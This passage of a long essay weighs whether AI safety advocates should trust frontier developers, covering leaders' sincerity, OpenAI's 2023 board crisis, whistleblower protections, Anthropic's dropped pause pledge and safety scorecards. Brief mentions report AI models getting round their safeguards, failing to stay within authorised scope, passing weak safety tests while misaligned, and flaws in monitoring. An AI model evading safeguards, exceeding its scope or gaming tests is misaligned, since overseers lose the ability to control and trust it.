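An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's pointed to its pause in training. The warnings also put the companies at odds with President Trump, who called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. A company that wanted only to avoid trouble would not invite that conflict. Amodei has also rejected advice to run cheerful advertising. In a passage that Willison (2026) posted in August, Amodei said that people distrust AI because they have distrusted companies and governments for decades, and that curing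 cancer would do more to win them over than a marketing campaign.

The two sides' evidence is compatible. A dentist earns money from a filling he recommends, but the patient may still need it. People with something to sell rarely need to lie, because they can choose which of their real beliefs to mention, when to mention them, and what remedy to recommend. Amodei can truly fear a catastrophe and also, without noticing, prefer oversight that suits Anthropic. Anthropic's record-breaking share sale in November proves only that its warnings did not scare investors away.

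This is why Stosz's observation is more useful than speculation about motives. A leader's fear doesn't show whether his proposed remedy is any good, and outsiders can examine the remedy without knowing whether he is frightened. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should bear in mind that an AI company pays her.

On balance, there is strong evidence that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sincerely believe the risks are real. The evidence is stronger for Amodei than for Altman. Former colleagues such as Richard Ngo dispute Altman's sincerity.

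### Why frightened people build it anyway

Coxon said when he resigned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him within minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him as writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and putting the chance above 10% within a decade. Yet Hubinger stayed in his job. The same fear can support opposite decisions, usually because people disagree about what would happen if they stopped.

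Many leaders of AI companies believe that things would go worse without them. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Kokotajlo says that senior people at these companies see themselves as the good side and think that stopping would make the situation more dangerous. Altman expressed a similar view in the same 2015 text that called for regulation, where he hoped that regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. Someone who holds this belief acts on their fear of AI by building it faster.

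The belief that one's own company is the safest also lets a person keep an exciting job, a fortune and a clear conscience. That makes it a likely product of motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting weak arguments for conclusions one would like to be true. At most one company can be the safest, so if the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each think theirs is, at least two of them are wrong. They would find the mistake hard to notice, because they know their own good intentions but judge their rivals by what those rivals release.

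Sincere people can also drift from their original goal without ever making a bad decision. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that researchers who set out to prevent extinction ended up solving the ordinary problem of "building a product that people will pay for". Making a chatbot do what its users want counts as alignment research and also makes the chatbot easier to sell. A team can spend years on such work, believing throughout that it is reducing the risk of extinction, and never have to choose between safety and revenue.

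Defenders of the companies can fairly reply that a convenient belief can be true, and that a critic who explains every decision by motivated reasoning has made his own view impossible to refute. Campaigners have comfortable beliefs too, such as the belief that a company which stopped would set an example instead of simply losing. The rivals are also real, as Zuckerberg showed when he refused Amodei's request to slow down. But these points show only that the leaders may be right about their rivals. They give advocates no reason to take the leaders' word for it when the leaders have so much to gain from one answer.

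### Who controls the company

A leader who wants to act may still be unable to, as Amodei's career shows. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley outlined how OpenAI might prevent an arms race by forming a coalition of companies that would work with an international body. By his account, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei led the people who wanted more caution, often lost, and eventually left with them to found Anthropic.

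DeepMind's founders had a similar difficulty. In the 2022 essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Alexander speculated that they had hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under careful leaders, who could then take their time checking everything. He added that Google, which owns DeepMind, had been taking away its autonomy. Ordinary employees have even less power. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said that constant reorganisation had made it harder for staff to influence the direction of the technology.

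Investors can replace executives or refuse them money, and a company that trains frontier models always needs more money. Even so, the head of a newly listed company can evidently impose a short delay, since Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay only eleven days after its shares began trading. Nobody knows whether shareholders would accept the extra year or two he would like.

Executives also tend to describe themselves as more constrained than they are. Irving thinks they exaggerate how much the race is a coordination problem between companies, since any one of them could stop. This is true, but a leader who expected to be replaced, or overtaken by someone worse, would not think stopping achieved much.

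### Whether a careful developer changes what others do

Defenders also claim that a careful company at the frontier improves its rivals' behaviour. It can show that a safety practice is affordable, hire people who care, and speak to governments with an authority that outsiders lack. Their best example is that Altman promised access for outside evaluators within hours of Amodei doing the same. OpenAI's later agreements fell short of that promise, but OpenAI might not have signed any without Anthropic's example.

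However, rivals copy products and speed as well as safety practices. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* complained that all the front-runners in the race were companies founded in the name of AI safety. The commenter thought the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into making AI more capable and had given a Chinese professor an argument for an all-out effort to beat the United States.

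The disagreement is over whether a careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe by joining the race more than it raises the risk by adding competition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 25% if only careless companies compete to build superintelligence, and that a careful company would build it with a 15% risk. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 20%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises both figures by six percentage points, the overall risk is 26%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

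Nobody has measured either effect. ChatGPT is good evidence that OpenAI sped up the race, but weaker evidence about Anthropic, which released its first chatbot later. Defenders can add that whether Anthropic should stop now is a separate question from whether it should have joined in 2021, because its rivals already exist and, if it closed, would keep its methods and probably hire many of its engineers. Advocates who regret the company's founding could therefore want it to carry on without contradicting themselves.

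### How much of the argument survives

The argument depends most on the claim that sincere people act on their beliefs, which is much weaker than the claim that they are sincere. Musk is a useful test because he is less constrained by investors than most chief executives. He has warned about AI since 2014 and largely controls his own AI company. In September he agreed with Amodei and expected research to go on as before. The more likely explanation is that he, like his competitors, thinks it is better to be in the race than out of it. Neither a lack of belief nor a lack of power explains his position well.

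Even if the argument shows only that the executives are sincere, advocates would be wrong to dismiss their warnings as advertising. Advocates could quote the warnings to legislators as the testimony of people who know the technology well. They would also have little reason to persuade these executives that AI is dangerous, since the executives already think so. Advocates would instead need to change the executives' belief that their own company makes things better, or the circumstances that make it so hard to stop.

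Developers' good faith would not by itself justify partnership, and might not even if the argument's other claims were true. A company leader who sincerely wants to slow down but fears being overtaken might benefit more from a strict law than from friendly advisers, and campaigners who oppose the company may do more than its partners to get that law passed. Partners may also neglect to test the company's reasons for continuing to build advanced AI. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes "pragmatic alignment" as a circle of people who accepted arguments about how to make advanced AI go well and almost never objected when others misused those arguments. Kokotajlo worries that the companies' sympathetic talk now uses up the political will to restrain them, which could happen even if the talk were sincere.

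## The argument for distrusting developers as institutions

Someone who accepts that Amodei and Altman sincerely fear AI can still refuse to rely on what Anthropic and OpenAI say. Competition and investors reward a developer for moving fast. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence that would show a model is dangerous. People who tried to restrain a developer from inside have lost. If all this is true, advocates should rely on a developer's claims and promises only as far as somebody can check or enforce them.

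Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board, supports this conclusion. He joined in September 2026 to serve on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk, so he evidently considers internal oversight worth his time. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk of losing control acceptably small.

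### Why speed pays

Developers need enormous sums for computing power, which gives investors and the owners of data centres leverage over them. In 2024 some effective altruists argued that a company that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore act like any other profit-seeking firm, whatever its founders intended. An investor who suspects that a company might withhold a finished model out of conscience has a reason to fund a rival instead. The short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that this pressure has limits, but it would be much harder to resist if a delay were long enough for a rival to overtake.

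Developers also have a commercial incentive to make their systems safe, but it is weakest for the severe risks that advocates care about most. OpenAI has argued that safe and reliable systems are critical to its business, and that most of America's largest companies would not use its tools otherwise. A chatbot that invents legal precedents does lose customers, so its maker has good reason to fix it. But customers would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and they may never hear about a model that does its damage inside the company.

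Altman told the podcaster Raj Shamani that several competing AI efforts are much better for the world than one person, company or country with too much power, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). That is a serious reason not to want a single developer, but several developers rushing to build AI may still need someone to restrain them all. Asked why so many of his former colleagues had started rival companies, Altman said that when the stakes are this high, many people trust only themselves to build the technology. If he is right, the founders of these companies don't simply assume that one another's intentions are good either.

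### What outsiders cannot see

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn*, which Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes at length. The signatories wrote that AI companies know much that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely different kinds of harm are. They wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else. They did not think all the companies could "be relied upon to share it voluntarily". Less than two weeks earlier, 16 companies had signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

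Employees could not easily fill the gap. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. The signatories asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns openly, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They said employees should use that route first once it existed, but until then should be free to go public without punishment.

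OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, and that it had to keep its technology from hostile countries. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a model could help someone make a weapon would be dangerous. But that is a reason to report such dangers to a regulator in confidence, and a company hotline does not reach a regulator.

The law now protects some whistleblowers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing employees who work on severe risks when they report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with the power to act, but not reports to newspapers or nonprofits.

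In October 2026, OpenAI was in a dispute over its dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The dispute centred on conversations with nonprofits. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns". It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what they had described, but gave no details.

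Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, and a consistent sceptic should not believe the researchers merely because they criticise the company. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR. The researchers also worried that their former colleagues would be afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI had a good reason for every dismissal, and it would leave outsiders knowing less.

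Outsiders do not know even how fast AI is advancing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, discussed this on The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she said that OpenAI and Anthropic use AI in more and more of their research and claim that this speeds it up. Many people inside the companies believe this and many outside doubt it. How urgently governments should act depends partly on who is right, and the companies hold the best evidence.

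OpenAI has begun to allow more outside scrutiny. The evaluators it admitted in November may see unfinished models, source code and training data. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential details from its findings, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss him without asking investors. Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four members who voted to remove him, had ties to effective altruism. People close to the AI safety movement therefore held about as much formal power over a leading developer as anyone could have.

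Altman returned within five days. About 700 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Toner said employees heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned with a new board. Many of them also owned shares that a collapse would have made worthless. Altman attributes their support to their shared mission. Toner gave up her board seat, and in December she said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the crisis (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*).

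The board said almost nothing in public about its reasons at the time. Fortune (2024) reported the fuller explanation that Toner gave the following May. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. Board members learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. According to BGR, Toner and McCauley also wrote in The Economist that several senior leaders had brought the board "grave concerns", including a belief that Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying".

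A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the board had not needed to dismiss him. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not shared the report with its staff or the public. Two members of the new board answered Toner in The Economist. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called their answer deeply misleading, but he is a longstanding critic of OpenAI. The report might settle some of this, but few people have read it.

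The institutional argument depends less on whether Altman lied than on the board's inability to make his removal last, even though it had the legal power to remove him. *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* took the episode as proof that companies can't police themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led an AI ethics team at Twitter, observed that OpenAI came out of it with a board like that of any other technology start-up. The effective altruists who wrote about investors' power in 2024 went further and considered it a mistake to blame Altman's character at all. They thought advocates had misjudged who held power, since the board had the legal authority but Microsoft had the computers and the employees could leave.

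Toner holds a version of both views. On Decoder she said she would of course vote to dismiss Altman again. When the interviewer asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she said her position was clear, but that we are in trouble if our hopes depend on any single person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people and points of view, which replacing Altman with someone more honest would not provide.

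The crisis was an imperfect test of the board as a safety check. Toner's complaint was about dishonesty, and nobody has shown that the board was trying to stop a particular dangerous model. The board also apparently had no plan for the reaction. A board that had published evidence of a danger and prepared the staff for it might have kept enough of them on its side.

OpenAI's structure has changed since then, partly because state attorneys general imposed conditions on its restructuring. Tyler Whitmer discusses these conditions in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview. The interview describes the Safety and Security Committee as having real powers but leaves open whether it will use them. The boards of the nonprofit and the company it oversees also have almost the same members, which makes it harder for one to restrain the other.

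### The essay against leniency

An essay on LessWrong in September 2026 criticised advocates for still treating the companies as well-meaning partners who only need to be questioned and persuaded. Many advocates know people at OpenAI or Anthropic and rightly think well of them, but the employees who answer their questions often can't change company policy or have strong reasons not to try. The author compared the advocates' approach with the response to He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos. Leading scientists condemned him and governments reacted quickly, although the author thinks much more is at stake with AI.

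The essay borrows another writer's suggestion to treat an AI company like an AI system that might be misaligned. Developers tend to trust a model that scores well on safety tests, has a pleasant personality and has not yet done much harm. The author accuses advocates of trusting developers for the same reasons. A misaligned model can pass a weak test, and so can a company that chooses which questions outside evaluators may ask.

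Passing a test is weak evidence that a developer is careful if careless developers usually pass it too. Take a hypothetical advocate who is 70% confident that a developer is careful. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones publish a reassuring report, reading one should raise her confidence to only about 71%. If instead 90% of careful companies and only 30% of careless ones pass an outside inspection, a pass should raise her confidence from 70% to about 88%. But if companies control what the inspectors see, and 85% of careless ones pass as a result, a pass should raise it to only about 71%.

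The comparison between a company and an AI model has a weakness, because employees can expose a company's faults, whereas a model can't be relied on to report its own. OpenAI's employees can resign, testify in court or publish a letter, as many have. Large deceptions are therefore harder to sustain in a company, though confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal discourage employees from speaking out.

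The author also speculated that a chief executive who believes his own company is the safest has a reason to win by shrewd means, keeping as much secret as possible while appearing a little more open than he has to be. If OpenAI and Anthropic had no serious incidents for a year, they might advertise this as progress in alignment when they had only improved their network security. The author admits this is conjecture, and such reasoning could turn every good result into further grounds for suspicion. The essay partly avoids this problem by listing actions that require real sacrifice and would earn a company gentler treatment.

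### Reading policy work as lobbying

The argument applies most directly to what developers say about how governments should regulate them, which in most industries would be called lobbying. AI companies employ governance researchers who publish what look like impartial proposals, and many advocates regard a job on such a team as a good career step. The effective altruists who wrote about investors' power in 2024 found this odd, since in other industries such a move would look like changing sides. These researchers don't need orders to protect profits, because they know which proposals their employer would hate and have salaries, shares and influence to lose. The same writers exempted technical safety researchers, because a company also gains from a model that does what people intend.

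In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) sees a more immediate danger in the people who build AI deciding how it is governed than in a machine catastrophe. Anthropic, for example, has published its own draft of a federal law. Even a good draft influences what legislators consider, because they tend to argue about what is in it and forget what its drafters left out.

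A lobbyist can still be right, and for years few people outside the companies knew enough about frontier models to write sensible rules for them. Lobbying is therefore a reason for legislators to get a second opinion from someone the company doesn't pay, rather than to dismiss the proposal. Getting one is easier now that governments and universities employ more people who understand the technology. Developers' influence also has limits. Toner said on Decoder, in an episode recorded the day after the November elections, that the industry's spending against candidates who had talked about regulating AI had not worked very well.

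### Does the argument prove too much?

Almost all of the argument also applies to governments, whose officials compete with foreign rivals, keep secrets and sometimes overrule their own inspectors. It applies to some extent to advocacy groups too, because an organisation whose donors fear AI has an interest in frightening news. If these pressures were enough to discredit a speaker, advocates could not believe anyone, including themselves.

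A sceptic can accept the comparison with governments and advocacy groups and still distrust developers. Democracies already use courts, auditors and elections so that nobody has to take a government's word. The main difference between developers and advocacy groups is how easily outsiders can check their claims. A reader can check a campaigner's claim about a published law, but only OpenAI and the people it admits can examine an unreleased OpenAI model. But because governments also need checking, a sceptic who wants the state to take control of AI needs to explain who will do it.

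The charge that the argument ignores differences between developers is harder to answer. The argument's best evidence about internal checks comes from OpenAI. Google pays for much of DeepMind's work out of its other businesses, and Musk controls xAI, so neither depends on outside investors in quite the way OpenAI did in 2023. Anthropic has a trust with a say in its governance, and no public crisis has tested it as the 2023 crisis tested OpenAI's board. That crisis is a reason not to assume that such arrangements will hold, though it doesn't show that all of them will fail.

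Advocates who distrust every developer equally give none of them a reason to be open. Outsiders know about the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system because OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine it. If advocates punish OpenAI for the findings and ignore companies that allow no outside review, secrecy becomes the safer policy. The essay against leniency acknowledges this danger and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as more open than their competitors, but still calls for much more pressure on all of them. Advocates can avoid this problem by treating a refusal to allow review as worse than an ordinary fault that a review finds.

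Distrusting a reliable developer does harm too. Its engineers spend time proving true claims, and good people may leave if outsiders treat them as suspects. The harm would be greatest in an emergency. Suppose Anthropic warned a government that one of its models could soon break into most of the world's computers, but could not publish the evidence without showing others how to do it. Officials who waited for independent proof might lose the only weeks in which they could act.

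For this reason it makes sense to ask for less proof of a warning than of a reassurance. A company that says its model is safe is asking others to relax their precautions, and if it is wrong, the harm could be irreversible. A false warning usually wastes time and money. It does more harm if it leads a careful company to stop while a careless one continues, or if it helps the company that gave it to obtain rules that favour it. Governments can reduce both dangers by sending inspectors cleared to see secret evidence and by applying the same restrictions to every developer.

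Taken literally, the argument's conclusion is also too strict. A company that has repeatedly kept expensive promises deserves some trust when it makes another, even before anyone can check it. Sceptics answer that past promises were easier to keep because less money was at stake. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much it has cost developers to keep their promises so far.

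## What kept and broken commitments show about trust

OpenAI and Anthropic have made enough promises about safety for outsiders to compare what they said with what they did. The table lists the best-known cases, together with three expensive steps from 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are missing because they have published fewer commitments that anyone could hold them to, so their absence is not evidence that they are reliable.

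| Company and date | What it said it would do | What happened | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Give its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years | The team reportedly never got close to this, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 | It was spreading the team's work across the company |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Release former employees from agreements that barred criticism | It did so, after the press exposed the agreements | Altman said he had not known that leavers could lose their shares |
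| Anthropic, about 2022 (disputed) | Not push the frontier of AI capabilities | It released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and said the model pushed the frontier | Staff said this had been an aim, never a policy |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Define each new level of safety tests before training models that needed the level below | It dropped the promise and acknowledged this in March 2025 | The promise added needless complexity |
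| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | It dropped the pledge in February 2026 | Pausing alone would not make the world safer |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Find ways round its own safeguards better than outside bounty hunters could, by January 2027 | It reported success in October 2026 | None needed |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Pause training and evaluation of most of its capable models | It stopped the work | A model had got round its safeguards |
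| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release GPT-6.1 Astra in October | It shelved the release | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delay pretraining its next model to January | The delay began | It wanted better security and alignment first |

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to its superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The promise was modest, because OpenAI's computing power was growing fast and that fifth would soon be a small part of the total. Fortune reported in May 2024 that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had been struggling for computing power. Outsiders learned of the shortfall from people who had left or were willing to talk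 to a reporter, because OpenAI had set up no way to check the promise.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had some departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. It addressed this publicly only in July 2024, two months after OpenAI was embarrassed by its own agreements, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind LessWrong, disclosed the practice. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recently been removing these terms and would not enforce them. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, said his explicitly barred him from doing so, and Habryka called McCandlish's statement a lie. The exposure led to a written rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which bars the company from using such clauses to discourage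 people from raising safety concerns publicly and lets anyone who signs one say so.

### The promise not to push the frontier

In its early years Anthropic said that it needed models close to the state of the art for safety research, but should not speed up the AI race. It once acted on this to its own disadvantage. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for research rather than releasing it, and that November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became the best-known chatbot in the world.

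Some people left private conversations with Amodei believing he had promised more. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, thought the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei in October 2022 and understood him to mean that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Anthropic announced no change of policy when it released Claude 3 Opus and called it an advance on the frontier, and some employees later said the company had never had such a policy.

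Investors may have read more into Amodei's words than he meant, or he may have lied to them. A LessWrong writer who set out these and other explanations argued that most call for the same response. He said that even an accidental misunderstanding is serious when someone is raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology, and that anyone misled once should discount the next reassurance. An AI safety researcher who thinks Anthropic was probably right to push the frontier still concluded that its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour.

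Without a public text, nobody can show that Anthropic broke a promise here. But Moskovitz and Branwen had no known reason to invent matching accounts, so Amodei probably at least left a false impression. An advocate who hears something similar from a developer today should ask for it in writing.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic promised in the first version of its written Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause training or deployment if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. The company now separates the safeguards it will adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

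Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was not good evidence that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards that later thresholds seemed to require were beyond any one company. The think tank RAND, for example, considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME the central reason in a remark quoted by Futurism: "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

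In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund describe a further problem with the old policy, which is that a company forced to pause when it crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit crossing it. They at first disliked the new version, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks its models are safe enough to continue. However, Anthropic still largely grades itself, and Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the reports.

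Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It says it will delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only until it believes it no longer has that lead. It also says it will delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Both promises apply only to models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams, and Anthropic decides whether the conditions are met.

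People still disagree about how firm the old pledge was. The policy's first edition allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, widened this to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The written pledge was therefore always conditional, but employees described it as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Hubinger later defended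 his remarks by saying he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and that he had never said they would not move.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, conceded that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding and that the company was responsible for this. He defends the change by arguing that binding promises about a fast-moving technology are easy to get wrong, and can then force a company to work on the wrong precautions. He thinks the old policy achieved a good deal anyway. It made many departments cooperate on blocking requests for help with biological weapons, which he believes would not have happened otherwise. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

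Most of the critics whom Mowshowitz quotes did not want Anthropic to keep the pledge for its own sake. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought that people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He still considered the change a broken promise, because people had relied on the pledge when deciding whether to support or join the company. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, saw a pattern in the assurances he had received. In 2022 employees told him not to worry because Anthropic would not push the frontier, and when that assurance lapsed they pointed to the scaling policy instead.

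Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by now and was working out which firm commitments have the most effect. Habryka replied that a commitment is not firm if its maker is still experimenting with it. The changelog of a newer edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supports Habryka's point, as it lists four more revisions between April and July.

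Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge are fairly good, but they were also reasons not to make it in 2023. Anthropic already had competitors then, any of which could have carried on while it paused. Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. A company can be right to drop a promise it had not thought through and still have gained recruits and goodwill from it.

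### Samin's charges and Ngo's objections

In November 2025, three months before version 3.0, the AI safety advocate Mikhail Samin published a long piece accusing Anthropic's leaders of misleading investors and staff, lobbying against rules they claimed to want, and quietly weakening their own policy. He argued that the company would stay untrustworthy unless its governance changed. His evidence varies considerably in quality.

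Readers can check the charges about the scaling policy. In the 2023 edition, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Later editions omit this promise, and the company's changelog doesn't mention its removal. The changelog confirms that Anthropic gave up its promise to define safety tests one level ahead. Samin says that promise had already disappeared from the previous edition, five months before the company acknowledged it. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model to need its stricter protections, Anthropic also decided that those protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that such a theft would add little to the risks the protections were meant to address, since someone seeking a weapon was more likely to get round the safeguards on a public model.

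Another charge concerns Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's public claim that the fines in New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, posed a real risk to smaller companies. Readers can check this claim against the bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, an amount few small companies could afford.

Other charges rest on sources Samin does not name. They include private lobbying in Europe against compulsory scaling policies, an attempt to kill the Californian safety bill SB 1047, and an effort by Clark to persuade a congressman that federal law should override state AI laws. Samin says he reviewed documents in some cases and withheld names to protect his sources. The public record on SB 1047 shows that Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained most of them, and sent the governor a mildly favourable letter that stopped short of formal support.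 An Anthropic researcher who replied to Samin called the claim that the company had watered down the bill "complicated", because it had tried to turn a bill that could not pass into a weaker one that could. He denied that the company had tried to kill the bill and said he had private information suggesting otherwise, but outsiders can check this no better than they can check Samin's evidence.

Richard Ngo agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and that someone should collect the evidence. But he thought Samin had written mainly to lower trust in the company, and he wanted Samin to specify whether Anthropic was untrustworthy compared with other AI developers, companies in general, or people in general. Ngo also thought Samin was too quick to treat a change of mind as deceit. He argued that outsiders underestimate how much the head of an AI company has to manage at once, so even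 a broadly trustworthy leader will drop some of it. He often could not tell what Samin knew from what Samin had inferred. For example, Samin wrote that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI, but did not compare their staff, computing power or executives' time. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.

Samin answered that a short verdict can be accurate even when its subject is complicated. He asked Ngo to name any unfair passage and promised to correct real mistakes. He had already addressed the point about changes of mind in his original post, where he argued that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their views should move in various directions, but they kept moving towards OpenAI's.

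This last argument is weaker than it looks as evidence of deceit, because growing competition could push honest leaders the same way every time. It is much better evidence about reliability, since pressure that has repeatedly moved Anthropic in one direction will probably do so again, whatever its leaders intend. Samin's documented cases therefore justify giving little weight to Anthropic's promises about its future conduct when keeping them would put it behind competitors, but not the stronger claim that its leaders set out to deceive. Ngo was right that a shorter list of proven cases would have been harder to dismiss, though he admitted that advocates had in the past erred more often by trusting too much than by accusing too freely.

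### Scoring all the promises

Lists like Samin's pick out failures, so scores that cover every promise of a certain kind are also useful. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani graded 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 scored zero.

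Because the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, a zero may mean that a company protects its models badly or that it doesn't disclose how it protects them. The difference matters little to someone deciding how far to rely on a company. However, the ranking is a poor guide to how a company behaves when a promise becomes expensive, since OpenAI came top a year after its superalignment team collapsed. Most of the White House commitments, such as publishing reports on what a model can do, cost little by comparison.

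The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a panel of outside experts to grade companies on their safety practices more broadly. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company scored above a D on planning for existential risk. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so the published grounds for each grade are worth reading. Both exercises put OpenAI near the top of a weak field, and neither supports dividing the companies simply into one that is trustworthy and several that are not.

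### What makes a signal costly

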